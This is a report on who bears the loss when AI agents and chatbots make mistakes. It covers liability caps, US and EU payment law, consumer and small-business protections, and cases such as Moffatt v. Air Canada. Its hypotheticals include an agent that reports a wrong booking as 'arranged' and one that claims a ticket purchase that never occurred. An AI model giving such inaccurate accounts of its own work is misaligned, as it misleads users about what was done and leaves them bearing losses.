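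A large customer has an advantage even if it negotiates no changes to the contract, because a liability cap based on fees rises with what the customer pays. If the firm with 20,000 tasks a year and the freelancer with 100 both pay $2.40 a task, the firm's cap is $48,000 and the freelancer's is $240. Each cap is 6% of that user's expected yearly loss, but a single failure costs $8,000. If the vendor is liable and the loss is a direct one, the firm could recover its losses from six failures in full, while the freelancer could recover 3% of the loss from one, too little to be worth claiming.

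Some terms that enterprises negotiate, such as access to logs, are worth more than a higher liability cap. Logs help a firm detect an error and prove who caused it. Service credits are worth little after a serious failure. They are deductions from later bills when a service misses a target, usually for availability, so an agent that stays online can meet the target even if it pays the wrong supplier every day.

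Another law firm, Faegre Drinker, suggests a larger change in *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026). The customer can buy finished work from a company that runs the agent, instead of licensing the agent. A firm would pay for correctly processed invoices, much as it does when it outsources accounts to people, and the provider would be responsible for their quality. The contract would set targets for timeliness and accuracy, with remedies for missing them. Faegre Drinker observes that most agents still come with ordinary software contracts, in which vendors seldom promise more than availability.

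Small users can also buy finished work, as the furniture restorer did when he paid a bookkeeper to prepare a tax return. The bookkeeper owed him a correct return, so he has someone to complain to. But the bookkeeper is a sole trader with modest savings, whose own claim against the vendor may be worth a few hundred dollars. Buying finished work moves the loss to the provider, which helps the buyer only if the provider can pay.

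### Guarantees of performance

OpenAI and Anysphere give businesses limited warranties. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects", provided the customer uses them as the agreement requires. If the documentation warns that the agent makes mistakes, those mistakes don't breach the warranty. OpenAI also declines to promise that output will be accurate or that the company will correct defects.

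A stronger guarantee would state an error rate. Faegre Drinker recommends that customers ask for one, along with measures such as turnaround time. When errors are hard to count, it suggests comparing the customer's costs before and after adopting the agent, though it concedes that savings are not evidence of accuracy. The costs should include the time the customer spends checking the work, or an agent that needs constant correction could appear to save money.

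Guaranteed error rates would suit large users better than small ones. Suppose a vendor promises that at most 0.5% of tasks will fail, and the true rate is twice that. A firm with 20,000 tasks would see about 200 failures instead of 100 and could easily show that the vendor had missed its target. A freelancer with 100 tasks would have a 63% chance of at least one failure, compared with 39% if the vendor had kept its promise, so one failure would be very weak evidence of a breach. A fixed payment for each confirmed failure would serve the freelancer better because it wouldn't require proving an error rate.

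Any guarantee also depends on the company behind it, as the allegations about Air AI's unpaid refunds show.

### Why vendors limit what they pay

Vendors give part of their reasoning in the terms. Anthropic tells individuals that it would not offer the service on these terms without the limits, and Anysphere uses almost the same words. Anthropic's terms for businesses call the limits "an essential basis of the bargain". Outsiders cannot check whether these companies would really withdraw the product, but they have a reasonable case. A vendor that charged each subscriber $240 a year and paid every $20,000 loss in full would spend its entire revenue if 1.2% of subscribers had one such loss each year. The freelancer in the running example expects to lose $4,000 a year, so a vendor that covered all of it would have to charge at least $4,240 a year, or $353 a month.

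The vendor also doesn't know how much each customer could lose if the agent fails. One subscriber may use it to tidy a folder of recipes while another uses it to run payroll, and both pay $20. If the price had to cover payroll losses, the first subscriber would be paying for risks the second chose to take.

The other main reason is control. OpenAI stresses that the user decides what an agent can access and what it may do. No vendor could have stopped Crane from leaving his token where the agent could access it, or Grigorev from approving the deletion, but a vendor could have built a product that made those decisions less dangerous.

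This argument is weaker for the agent's own behaviour. Clifford Chance notes that the supplier largely controls whether the agent acts properly within the permissions it has been given. Users of Claude Code didn't make the three changes that worsened its answers in early 2026, and couldn't have undone them. A cap based on control would treat a user who grants too much access differently from a vendor that ships a faulty update. The caps in these contracts mostly don't make that distinction unless the fault amounts to gross negligence, and whether they should is disputed.

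## Can a consumer get money back after an agent's mistake?

A traveller asks an AI agent to book one night in a Chicago hotel for under $250. The agent books a non-refundable room for $520 and reports that everything is arranged. The traveller sees the price the next morning.

The hotel has done nothing wrong, since it advertised a room at $520, took a valid payment and is holding the room. It may cancel the booking as a favour if asked, but American law gives guests no general right to back out of an online hotel booking. A traveller who stays in the room has overspent by at least $270. One who has to book another for $240, perhaps because the first is on the wrong side of the city, has lost the full $520.

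In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026), the founder of Integria AI, gives the example of an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday that books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. She calls such purchases "authorized, delivered, and wrong" and writes that no rule today determines who bears the loss.

The law firm Goodwin, in its guide *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, distinguishes two disputes a consumer may have after an agent's mistake. The dispute with the bank is about whether the payment was authorised, which Goodwin considers largely settled, mostly in the bank's favour. The dispute with the company that provides the agent is about whether the agent did what it was told, and that question is still open.

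### Why a debit-card payment may count as authorised

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects consumers when money leaves their bank accounts electronically. Its detailed rules, in Regulation E, cover debit cards and payment apps. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

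Regulation E may not protect the traveller, even though the agent only had authority to spend less than $250. If a consumer gives someone the means of access to an account, such as a card number or password, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised unless the consumer has already told the bank that the person may no longer make them. The official commentary on the regulation applies this to a relative or co-worker who borrows a card and spends more than the owner allowed, leaving the owner liable for the full amount.

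Goodwin applies the same reasoning to an agent that goes beyond what the consumer intended. The traveller gains little by objecting that software is not a person. If the agent is only a tool, the traveller made the payment, and if the vendor counts as the person who made it, the traveller gave the vendor access. Congress passed the Act in 1978, long before anyone had to choose between these readings.

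As the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) points out, another obstacle is that the consumer must have received no benefit. A traveller who slept in the $520 room would find this requirement hard to meet.

Dickinson Bradshaw also asks whether a vendor could have obtained the consumer's details by fraud if it led the consumer to believe the agent would never make such a purchase. The Bureau treats a consumer who was tricked into sharing account details as not having given access. This would protect someone who gave a card number to a fake shopping agent built to steal it. Knowingly lying about an agent's spending limits might come close to this kind of fraud, but an ordinary mistake by a genuine product probably would not.

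Because of the exception, a traveller who carefully used a faulty agent can lose $520. The loss could have been much smaller if a thief had stolen the debit card and booked the same room. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, explains that a consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft owes at most $50. Someone who reports it later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the theft, owes at most $500. After that, there is no limit on the consumer's liability for further transfers that an earlier report would have prevented. The bank can't raise these amounts for carelessness, even if the consumer wrote the PIN on the card.

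Consumers who stop trusting an agent should tell their bank as well as the vendor, because the exception ends when the bank receives notice. Disconnecting the agent in the vendor's settings may not be enough.

Regulation E still covers several problems that can arise when a consumer uses an agent. If the agent correctly books a room for $240 and the hotel takes $520, that is an incorrect transfer. If criminals steal the traveller's card details from the vendor's computers and spend the money, that is an unauthorised transfer. In either case, the bank must investigate promptly, can't insist that the customer contact the merchant first, and must correct an error within one business day of confirming it. No contract can waive these rights. However, they mostly cover dishonest outsiders and inaccurate payments, whereas the agent in the earlier hotel case paid exactly the amount it intended to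 pay.

The consumer may also have no payment to dispute. In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, editor-in-chief Chana Schoenberger asks about an agent that says it has bought a plane ticket when it hasn't, leaving the customer to find out at the airport. A bank can't reverse a purchase that never happened, so any claim for the missed trip would have to be against the agent's vendor.

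### Credit cards and bank transfers

A credit card gives the traveller a better chance. The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, though here too the agent's payment may count as authorised. According to Goodwin, a payment is authorised if the agent had "apparent" authority, meaning the cardholder's own conduct made the agent look entitled to pay. A hotel that receives valid card details from an agent has little reason to suspect a $250 limit.

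But the Act also lets cardholders dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The traveller could cancel at once, refuse the room and argue that they never accepted it. The hotel would reply that it is offering what the agent agreed to. It could add that Regulation Z also mentions acceptance by the consumer's "designee", which may well describe an agent sent to make a booking. A traveller who complains only after checking out has a much weaker case.

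Consumers may also have to go without the money while a dispute is investigated. A credit-card holder can generally withhold the disputed amount during that time, but a debit-card payment has already left the account. In the Federal Reserve survey described earlier, three in ten American adults could not have paid even $500 from savings alone.

If the traveller wins, the hotel will usually bear the loss. Goodwin warns merchants to expect customers who merely dislike an agent's choice to claim a failure of delivery or acceptance. Merchants with many reversed payments may face penalties or lose their ability to take cards. A large hotel chain can negotiate a contract that passes the risk to the agent platform, but a family guesthouse is less likely to have the bargaining power. Card rules can therefore protect a small user by moving the loss to a small business, while the vendor whose agent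 made the mistake pays nothing.

Whether a consumer can recover a bank transfer depends on the type of transfer. Regulation E covers payments from a personal account through an app, so the exception for people given access applies again. Wire transfers fall under Article 4A, a part of state commercial law. If the bank and its customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by even an unauthorised payment.

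| How the traveller paid $520 | What mainly decides the dispute | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card | Whether the traveller gave the agent access | The bank probably refuses a refund |
| Credit card | Whether the traveller accepted the room, and whether the hotel delivered as agreed | Uncertain, and the hotel usually bears the loss if the traveller wins |
| Payment app | Whether the traveller gave the agent access | The bank probably refuses a refund |
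| Wire transfer | Whether the bank followed the agreed security procedure | The bank probably refuses a refund |

JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that try to shop with a card number supplied by the customer, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Blocking an agent prevents a $520 booking mistake, but it also prevents the agent from making the booking correctly.

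### Taking the claim to the vendor

No payment statute settles whether the vendor owes the traveller anything. Goodwin expects courts to apply general legal principles case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

The traveller has unusually good evidence because "under $250" has only one reasonable meaning, whereas many instructions have several. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves only an hour to clear customs and check in the bags again. The passenger didn't specify that the connection had to be long enough to make, because nobody would think to. The vendor can argue that its agent followed the instructions, and the passenger can reply that some conditions are too obvious to mention.

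Even if the breach is clear, the traveller may not recover the full $270 overspent. After a year on a $20 monthly plan, the liability cap in OpenAI's American terms would be $240.

The traveller may pay through an intermediary between them and the bank, such as Link, a digital wallet owned by the payments company Stripe. Link lets customers connect an agent but makes them responsible for its purchases, even when the agent chooses a different product, merchant or option from the one they intended. Link may refund duplicate charges, charges made after the customer disconnected the agent, and charges made without the customer's biometric approval. It pays at most $500 per transaction, so even a successful claim for the hotel room would leave the traveller $20 short.

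Link tells customers to contact the agent platform about an agent's own error. OpenAI tells users in its terms to report a wrong payment to their bank or payment provider. Someone who used an OpenAI agent with Link could therefore be sent from Link to OpenAI, and then to a bank that considers the payment authorised. Although each company has some basis for its answer, the traveller is still left with the $520 room.

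### When the user approves the purchase

The newest payment systems prompt the user before paying. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched a wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa that lets its agents buy things without seeing the user's real card details. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check on every purchase and promises that users keep their existing card protections for eligible disputes.

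Requiring the user to approve the final cart can prevent errors, but it can also make the user responsible for any they miss. A traveller could see the $520 price and refuse it. If they approved it without reading, a later claim would be much harder because they had agreed to the price directly.

Most testers in Anthropic's coding study approved a dangerous command when prompted, which gives some reason to worry that shoppers will approve an agent's mistakes too. Shoppers should do better, because a hotel price is much easier to understand than a command and people have more reason to check when they are spending their own money. But they may still miss wrong dates or a non-refundable rate unless the checkout shows these as clearly as the price.

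Wagman expects vendors to drop approval for each purchase, because an agent that needs it is only "a faster checkout button". She would let users approve an instruction in advance, including their priorities and conditions, such as never to buy anything non-refundable without asking. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already uses digitally signed records of what a user asked for and approved. Such a record could prove that the traveller set a $250 limit, but not that the agent interpreted a vaguer wish correctly.

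### American Express's promise, and Visa's rules

American Express has promised to pay for some of these errors itself. On 14 April 2026, the company announced tools for developers who build shopping agents, together with a scheme called Amex Agent Purchase Protection. The American Express press release called it an industry first, but worded the commitment in the future tense. The terms on American Express' *The next generation of commerce* set several conditions:

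- The customer must pay with an eligible American Express credit card issued in the United States.
- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer tools.
- The agent must send American Express a record of what the customer wanted to buy, which the customer has authenticated.
- The purchase must differ from that record.
- The customer must first try to return the purchase to the merchant, where a return is possible.

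If a claim succeeds, American Express would cover the whole transaction and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. The hotel booking fits these terms well because the $520 price can easily be checked against the traveller's $250 limit. If the traveller had asked for the "best" hotel, or a "really nice" one, the company might reject the claim as too subjective to verify. The scheme would therefore help most when the instructions are clear, which is also when the user has the strongest case against the vendor.

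American Express's scheme may clash with the approval step. Suppose the traveller asks for a room under $250 and then approves a cart that contains the $520 room. If the authenticated record is the original request, the purchase differs from it and American Express should pay. If the record is the approved cart, there is no error to cover. American Express has said that full terms will come later, and which record counts is one of the points they need to settle.

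American Express expects to recover the cost of refunds through growth. Luke Gebb, its head of innovation, told Kubinec (2026), in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, that agents would improve and that confident customers would make more purchases with its cards. If, for illustration, the company keeps 2% of each purchase, it earns $5 on a $250 booking. A $520 refund would use up its income from 104 bookings, so the company would earn money only if the agent made such errors in fewer than about one in a hundred bookings. A card company handles enough purchases to spread the cost of occasional refunds of this size across them.

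There is no sign yet that the protection has started. In October 2026, Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) reported on the American Express system for checking a customer's intent before an agent pays, which would provide the record the scheme depends on. ChatGPT Wallet then became the first product to use the developer tools. Apetrei (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, reported on 4 December that purchases through the wallet carry the usual benefits and protections of the customer's card. She does not mention any cover for agent errors, so a traveller who books today cannot assume they have it.

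Visa has focused on preventing and recording errors. According to Goodwin, its rules require companies that provide agent payments to register with the network, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, keep records of each transaction, and apply controls that match what the user delegated. If the platform had made the traveller's $250 limit one of these controls, it would have blocked the $520 payment before the hotel received it.

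As Goodwin describes them, these rules contain no promise to repay the traveller. A company that complies will probably avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it for breaking a contract or exceeding their instructions. The records should help customers sue if they can get access to them.

### Who banks and officials think should pay

American banks see a gap in the law but have not asked for an immediate new rule. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, held a two-day meeting on the subject in autumn 2025 and published the results as *Agentic AI Payments*. In its announcement, *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI*, the association points to possible gaps in how the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the Truth in Lending Act apply to purchases by agents. It favours early cooperation between companies and policymakers, and asks whether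 existing public and private rules can be adapted.

The Consumer Bankers Association has also argued that clear liability rules help new technology spread. Its paper *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* gives the Electronic Fund Transfer Act as an example, since consumers trusted electronic payments more once they knew how much they could lose. The argument is reasonable, but it does not settle who should pay for an agent's mistake. Banks already have to handle their customers' disputes, so they would benefit from a clear rule that put these losses on somebody else. In December 2025, the association encouraged members of a congressional committee to apply existing financial rules to nonbank companies.

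Consumer advocates attended the association's meeting, but its confidentiality rules barred participants from revealing who said what, so the white paper can't be read as a statement of the advocates' position. Groups such as the National Consumer Law Center have long wanted Congress to extend the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to payments that scammers trick people into making themselves. That campaign is about fraud, rather than mistakes by a legitimate agent, such as booking the wrong room. But its supporters argue that payment companies can do more than their customers to prevent losses, and that argument also applies to agents' mistakes.

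PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The traveller would then have a claim against the vendor without having to argue with the hotel or bank. This was an opinion given on a panel, not a ruling.

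Regulators are still working out their answers. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce* reports that Kaitlin Asrow, acting head of New York's Department of Financial Services, said in June that her agency was considering how its existing consumer protections should apply to agents. Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster asked the same month whether the law was ready for a payment that "goes off the rails" because of an agent.

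### The same booking in Europe

Suppose the traveller lives in the European Union, sets a limit of €250 and finds a charge of €520. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Before an online payment, European banks must usually check the customer's identity in two ways and show the amount and the recipient. They can skip this for some low-risk payments, but only up to €500. The traveller would therefore often see the €520 charge on a phone before the money moved, unless an earlier approval allowed the hotel to charge the card later.

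A traveller who approves the charge without reading it has authorised it. If the agent paid without this approval, the traveller could argue that they had consented to spending only up to €250. The directive has no direct equivalent of the American exception for people the customer has given access, and the bank can't prove consent merely by showing that someone used the card. The bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. But customers must keep their security details safe, and those who are grossly negligent bear the whole loss. This route is more promising than Regulation E but far from certain, because giving an agent a banking password might count as gross negligence.

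The directive also allows refunds of some authorised card payments when the payer did not know the exact amount in advance and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. This could matter if the traveller had given the hotel open-ended permission to charge the card. It probably doesn't apply when the agent confirmed a price of €520 at checkout.

European consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. This helps when an agent makes a mistake, because the buyer doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. If the agent orders the wrong suitcase, the buyer can send it back and will usually lose at most the return postage. But the right doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so the buyer can't use it to get back the price of a non-refundable room.

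Consumers in the EU may have a stronger claim against the vendor than those in the United States. EU law requires digital services to do what the contract promises and what consumers can reasonably expect. If an agent ignores a clear price limit, the user can ask the vendor to fix the service, and may be entitled to a lower price or to end the contract. With a €20 subscription, these remedies won't cover the room the agent booked. Compensation for the room depends on national law, and the vendor may try to limit it in its terms.

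Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties' rights at the consumer's expense. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a company performs badly or not at all. A term that caps the vendor's liability for its own mistakes at a few months' fees may well be unfair, though a court would have to judge the whole contract. Even if the court struck out the cap, the consumer would still have to show that the vendor owed compensation.

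### A hotel bill and a folder of photographs

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without requiring proof that they were careless. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An agent released earlier stays under the 1985 rules unless its maker later changes it substantially, and a software update can count as such a change.

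The new directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the traveller can't use it to recover the €520 hotel bill. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes. If the same agent had deleted the traveller's family photographs while looking for a passport scan, the cost of recovering them could qualify, though a traveller with a free backup would probably have no loss to claim.

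The directive makes claims for qualifying losses easier to prove. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. But once the claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

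These rules could help a consumer who has neither the agent's logs nor an engineer to read them. A vendor can't use its contract to exclude or limit this liability, so the caps that would restrict a claim over the hotel room wouldn't apply to one over the photographs. The consumer might care more about the photographs, but most shopping errors cost people money without destroying anything.

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, which includes an article on AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before it becomes law. Until then, a traveller has to rely on the existing rules.

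### The United Kingdom

British payment law still resembles the EU's, so the traveller's bank would again ask whether there was consent. If the traveller paid with a British credit card, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act also makes the card issuer jointly liable with the seller for a breach of contract or misrepresentation, provided the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. This helps if the hotel closes before the traveller arrives, but a hotel that provides the room it promised has not broken its contract.

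The section could conceivably help indirectly. If the traveller had paid more than £100 by credit card for a year's subscription to the agent, and the vendor had broken its contract by ignoring the price limit, the card issuer might be liable for the resulting loss along with the vendor. A £20 monthly subscription would fall below the threshold. The traveller would also have to prove the breach and deal with any valid limit on the vendor's liability, so the claim would be much more complicated than one against a hotel that closed.

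The Competition and Markets Authority, whose work in 2026 included AI agents and consumers, can also require a company to compensate its customers. Since April 2025, it has been able to do this without first going to court if it decides that the company has broken certain consumer laws. It can also fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. This suits errors that cost many people small amounts, since nobody has to bring a separate claim over £20. But the authority chooses its cases, and it would be unlikely to pursue an honest mistake in one hotel booking unless the vendor had misled its customers or treated many of them unfairly.

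## What protection do freelancers and small firms have?

A freelance bookkeeper who uses an AI agent buys a subscription from the vendor and sells tax returns to clients. The law usually treats the bookkeeper as a business in both contracts. A business has fewer rights than a consumer when it buys software, and it is responsible to its customers for the services it sells, including any part that an agent produced.

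If the restorer claims the $2,500 he lost because of the wrong tax return and wins, the bookkeeper will have lost $3,700, including unpaid time, and can recover at most $240 from the vendor of a $20 plan. A bookkeeper at a large accounting firm who filed the same return would usually pay nothing, because employers are liable for their employees' mistakes.

The restorer can bring a claim without knowing anything about AI, because he hired someone to prepare a return with reasonable care and the return was wrong. A court would ask what a competent bookkeeper would have done before filing. The bookkeeper might have a defence if they made a sensible check, of a kind that misses one error in four, and this was one of the errors it missed. Filing the agent's work unchecked would be much harder to defend. If the bookkeeper had promised a correct return, and not just careful work, even a good check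 might not be enough.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known early ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said that travellers could apply for the lower fare after their trip, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel.

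Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt claimed C$880 without a lawyer, and the tribunal decided the case from written submissions.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this a remarkable argument and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity". (California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), a legislative staff analysis, reproduces a news report that wrongly attributes the phrase to the airline.) Rivers considered the chatbot simply part of the website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make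 the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

He awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, or C$812.02 in total. By his own figures the damages should have been C$670.88, but two addition errors in the decision lowered them by C$10 each.

The ruling is weaker than its fame suggests. Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis in a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms it relied on. A company with test records and a clear contract might have done better.

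### What later courts decided

Many small firms would like to argue in their defence that somebody else built their chatbot, and a German case dealt with that argument. Aesthetify sells minimally invasive cosmetic treatments. In April 2025, the chatbot on its website told a visitor that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They are doctors, but neither has that qualification. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, complained and then sued.

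Aesthetify told the court that an outside company had built the chatbot and trained it only on Aesthetify's own correct texts. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could have foreseen the answers, and that the public knows such systems make mistakes. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments on 12 May 2026 because Aesthetify had chosen to run the chatbot and could control its answers. The judges thought Aesthetify had proved this control when it stopped the false answers with an added instruction and a keyword filter. They also held Aesthetify responsible for its outside contractor.

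The court ordered the company to stop making the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per breach, and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. The association did not have to prove that a patient had lost money, so a client who sued for damages would have to prove more. The court did not decide what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. In June, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not yet final, because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

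Other German courts have ruled against companies that run the AI themselves. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes a Hamburg case in which the chatbot Grok falsely claimed that an association received government money. In June, a court in Munich held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier and Sanders's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that users can check for themselves. These decisions could help a small firm because false factual claims about a company infringe its rights under German law, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*.

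In January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court ruled the other way, rejecting a user's claim against the provider of an AI app. The app had invented a university campus, insisted it was real, promised the user ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in that court. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the promise did not bind the provider and that Chinese courts require some fault by the provider, so an error alone does not make it liable. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, adds that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf. The app was a general assistant answering a question about a university its provider did not run, whereas Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares. A bookkeeper whose agent tells clients about the bookkeeper's own services is closer to Air Canada's position.

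DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for what chatbots tell customers on companies' own websites. This goes a little further than *Moffatt*, which depended on a lack of reasonable care. As of June 2026, the law firm knew of no similar American decision. All these cases concern statements, not actions, but a court that holds a company liable for its chatbot's wrong answer seems unlikely to excuse a bookkeeper for an agent's wrong filing.

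Small businesses probably settle most of these disputes without a ruling. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) describes a Canadian dealership that paid more for a used car after a chatbot error. The dealership was responsible for resolving the dispute because it operates independently of BMW (Miami Herald, 2026).

*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law-journal post, argues that a business should take responsibility for what its chatbot says. It discusses a British seller whose chatbot gave a customer 80% off an order of more than £8,000, a story that comes from an anonymous Reddit post. If the story is true, the seller may still have a defence, because English law generally doesn't let a buyer enforce an offer that they knew was a mistake.

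### California's ban on blaming the agent

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". The ban covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, with no exception for small businesses or private users, so it applies to a bookkeeper who uses the AI as well as to the vendor and the model's developer.

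The law removes a defence but does not create a new claim. The restorer would still have to prove that the bookkeeper owed him a duty, breached it and caused the loss. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and who else was at fault. The bookkeeper could therefore show that the vendor had released a faulty update the day before the filing. But in California, each party at fault for a financial loss can generally be held liable for all of it. The restorer could collect the full $2,500 from the bookkeeper, who would then have to pursue the vendor for its share, and the liability cap might limit that recovery.

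AB 316 also helps the bookkeeper as a buyer, since the vendor can't defend against a claim by arguing that the agent acted on its own. But it may add little protection, because the Senate analysis found no case in which a defendant had used that argument successfully, and described the bill as a precaution. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared it would exclude all evidence about how an AI system worked. Legislators added wording on causation and comparative fault, which addresses much of that objection.

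### What a small firm can claim as a buyer

In most countries, whether a freelancer is legally a consumer depends on why they bought the product, not on whether the contract is labelled "consumer terms". A bookkeeper who bought it to prepare clients' tax returns is acting as a business and must rely on rules that also protect businesses, which vary widely.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives freelancers and small firms very little protection. Only people can claim under it, so a limited company gets nothing. A sole trader can claim, but not for property used exclusively for work, data used for work, or purely financial losses such as the restorer's penalty.

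British law is more useful. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business of any size that buys on the seller's written standard terms can challenge a liability cap, and the seller must prove that the cap was reasonable when the parties made the contract. Judges consider the two sides' bargaining strength, the seller's resources and whether the seller could have insured itself. In the 1990s case *St Albans v. ICL*, a software error cost a local council more than £1 million, and the courts refused to enforce a £100,000 cap for the supplier, which had £50 million of insurance.

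A bookkeeper who could only accept or reject a £240 cap would have a similar argument. The vendor could reply that a £20 subscription can't cover tax penalties and that bookkeepers can insure their own practices. Even if the court struck out the cap, the bookkeeper would still have to prove that the vendor had broken the contract or been negligent. The Act often doesn't apply when foreign law governs the contract, which is a serious problem if the vendor is American.

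Germany is stricter with sellers. Its courts review standard terms between businesses and reject those that put the other side at an unreasonable disadvantage. A vendor usually can't use standard terms to cap its liability for gross negligence. It also can't cap liability for breaking the contract's essential duties below the typical, foreseeable damage, and €240 is far below the foreseeable cost of a wrong tax return. An invalid cap is void in full, so the vendor has unlimited liability under the general law. Some companies choose Swiss law for cross-border contracts partly to avoid these rules.

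Since November 2023, Australia's unfair-terms law has protected businesses with fewer than 100 employees or a yearly turnover below A$10 million when they accept a standard contract. A term is unfair and void if it creates a significant imbalance, goes beyond what the seller reasonably needs to protect itself, and would harm the other side. Companies that use such terms risk fines of A$50 million or more.

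A separate Australian rule counts a business as a consumer when it buys almost any service for up to A$100,000. The seller must then provide the service with due care and skill, whatever the contract says. But if people don't ordinarily buy the service for private use, the seller may limit its liability to redoing the work or paying for someone else to redo it, if that is fair. This exception probably covers a specialised bookkeeping agent but not a general assistant that also plans holidays, so a freelancer might be better protected with the general assistant.

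American courts can refuse to enforce an "unconscionable" contract term. In California, this requires both an unfair bargaining process, such as a lack of real choice, and a harshly one-sided result. A strong showing of one can make up for a weaker showing of the other. Businesses rarely win with this argument, but a farming company did in *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982), after its new tomato-sorting equipment couldn't handle the harvest. A California appeal court refused to enforce the seller's disclaimer of warranties and its exclusion of consequential losses. A software vendor facing this argument would point out that its product is cheap, that competitors exist and that the user could have declined.

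Some American states give small businesses more protection by statute. Texas, the state whose courts are named for disputes in Anysphere's terms, lets businesses with less than $25 million in assets sue under its consumer protection law over deceptive or unconscionable conduct. The law also makes it hard for sellers to get small buyers to waive these rights. But it does not guarantee that an agent works, and the bookkeeper would need to show more than one honest mistake.

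### One account for work and home

Many freelancers use the same subscription for client work and household tasks. Suppose the bookkeeper gives an agent 70 five-minute household errands and 30 forty-minute client returns a month. The use is 70% private if measured by number of tasks, but 77% work if measured by time.

Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act, someone is a consumer if they are acting wholly or mainly outside their business. EU law on unfair terms similarly allows some professional use, as long as it is not the main purpose of the contract as a whole. Neither rule gives a formula for measuring work use, so a bookkeeper who uses an agent for both work and personal tasks can't be sure of counting as a consumer. EU law is stricter about who can use the rules that let consumers sue where they live, and a person with a mixed contract must show that the work use was negligible.

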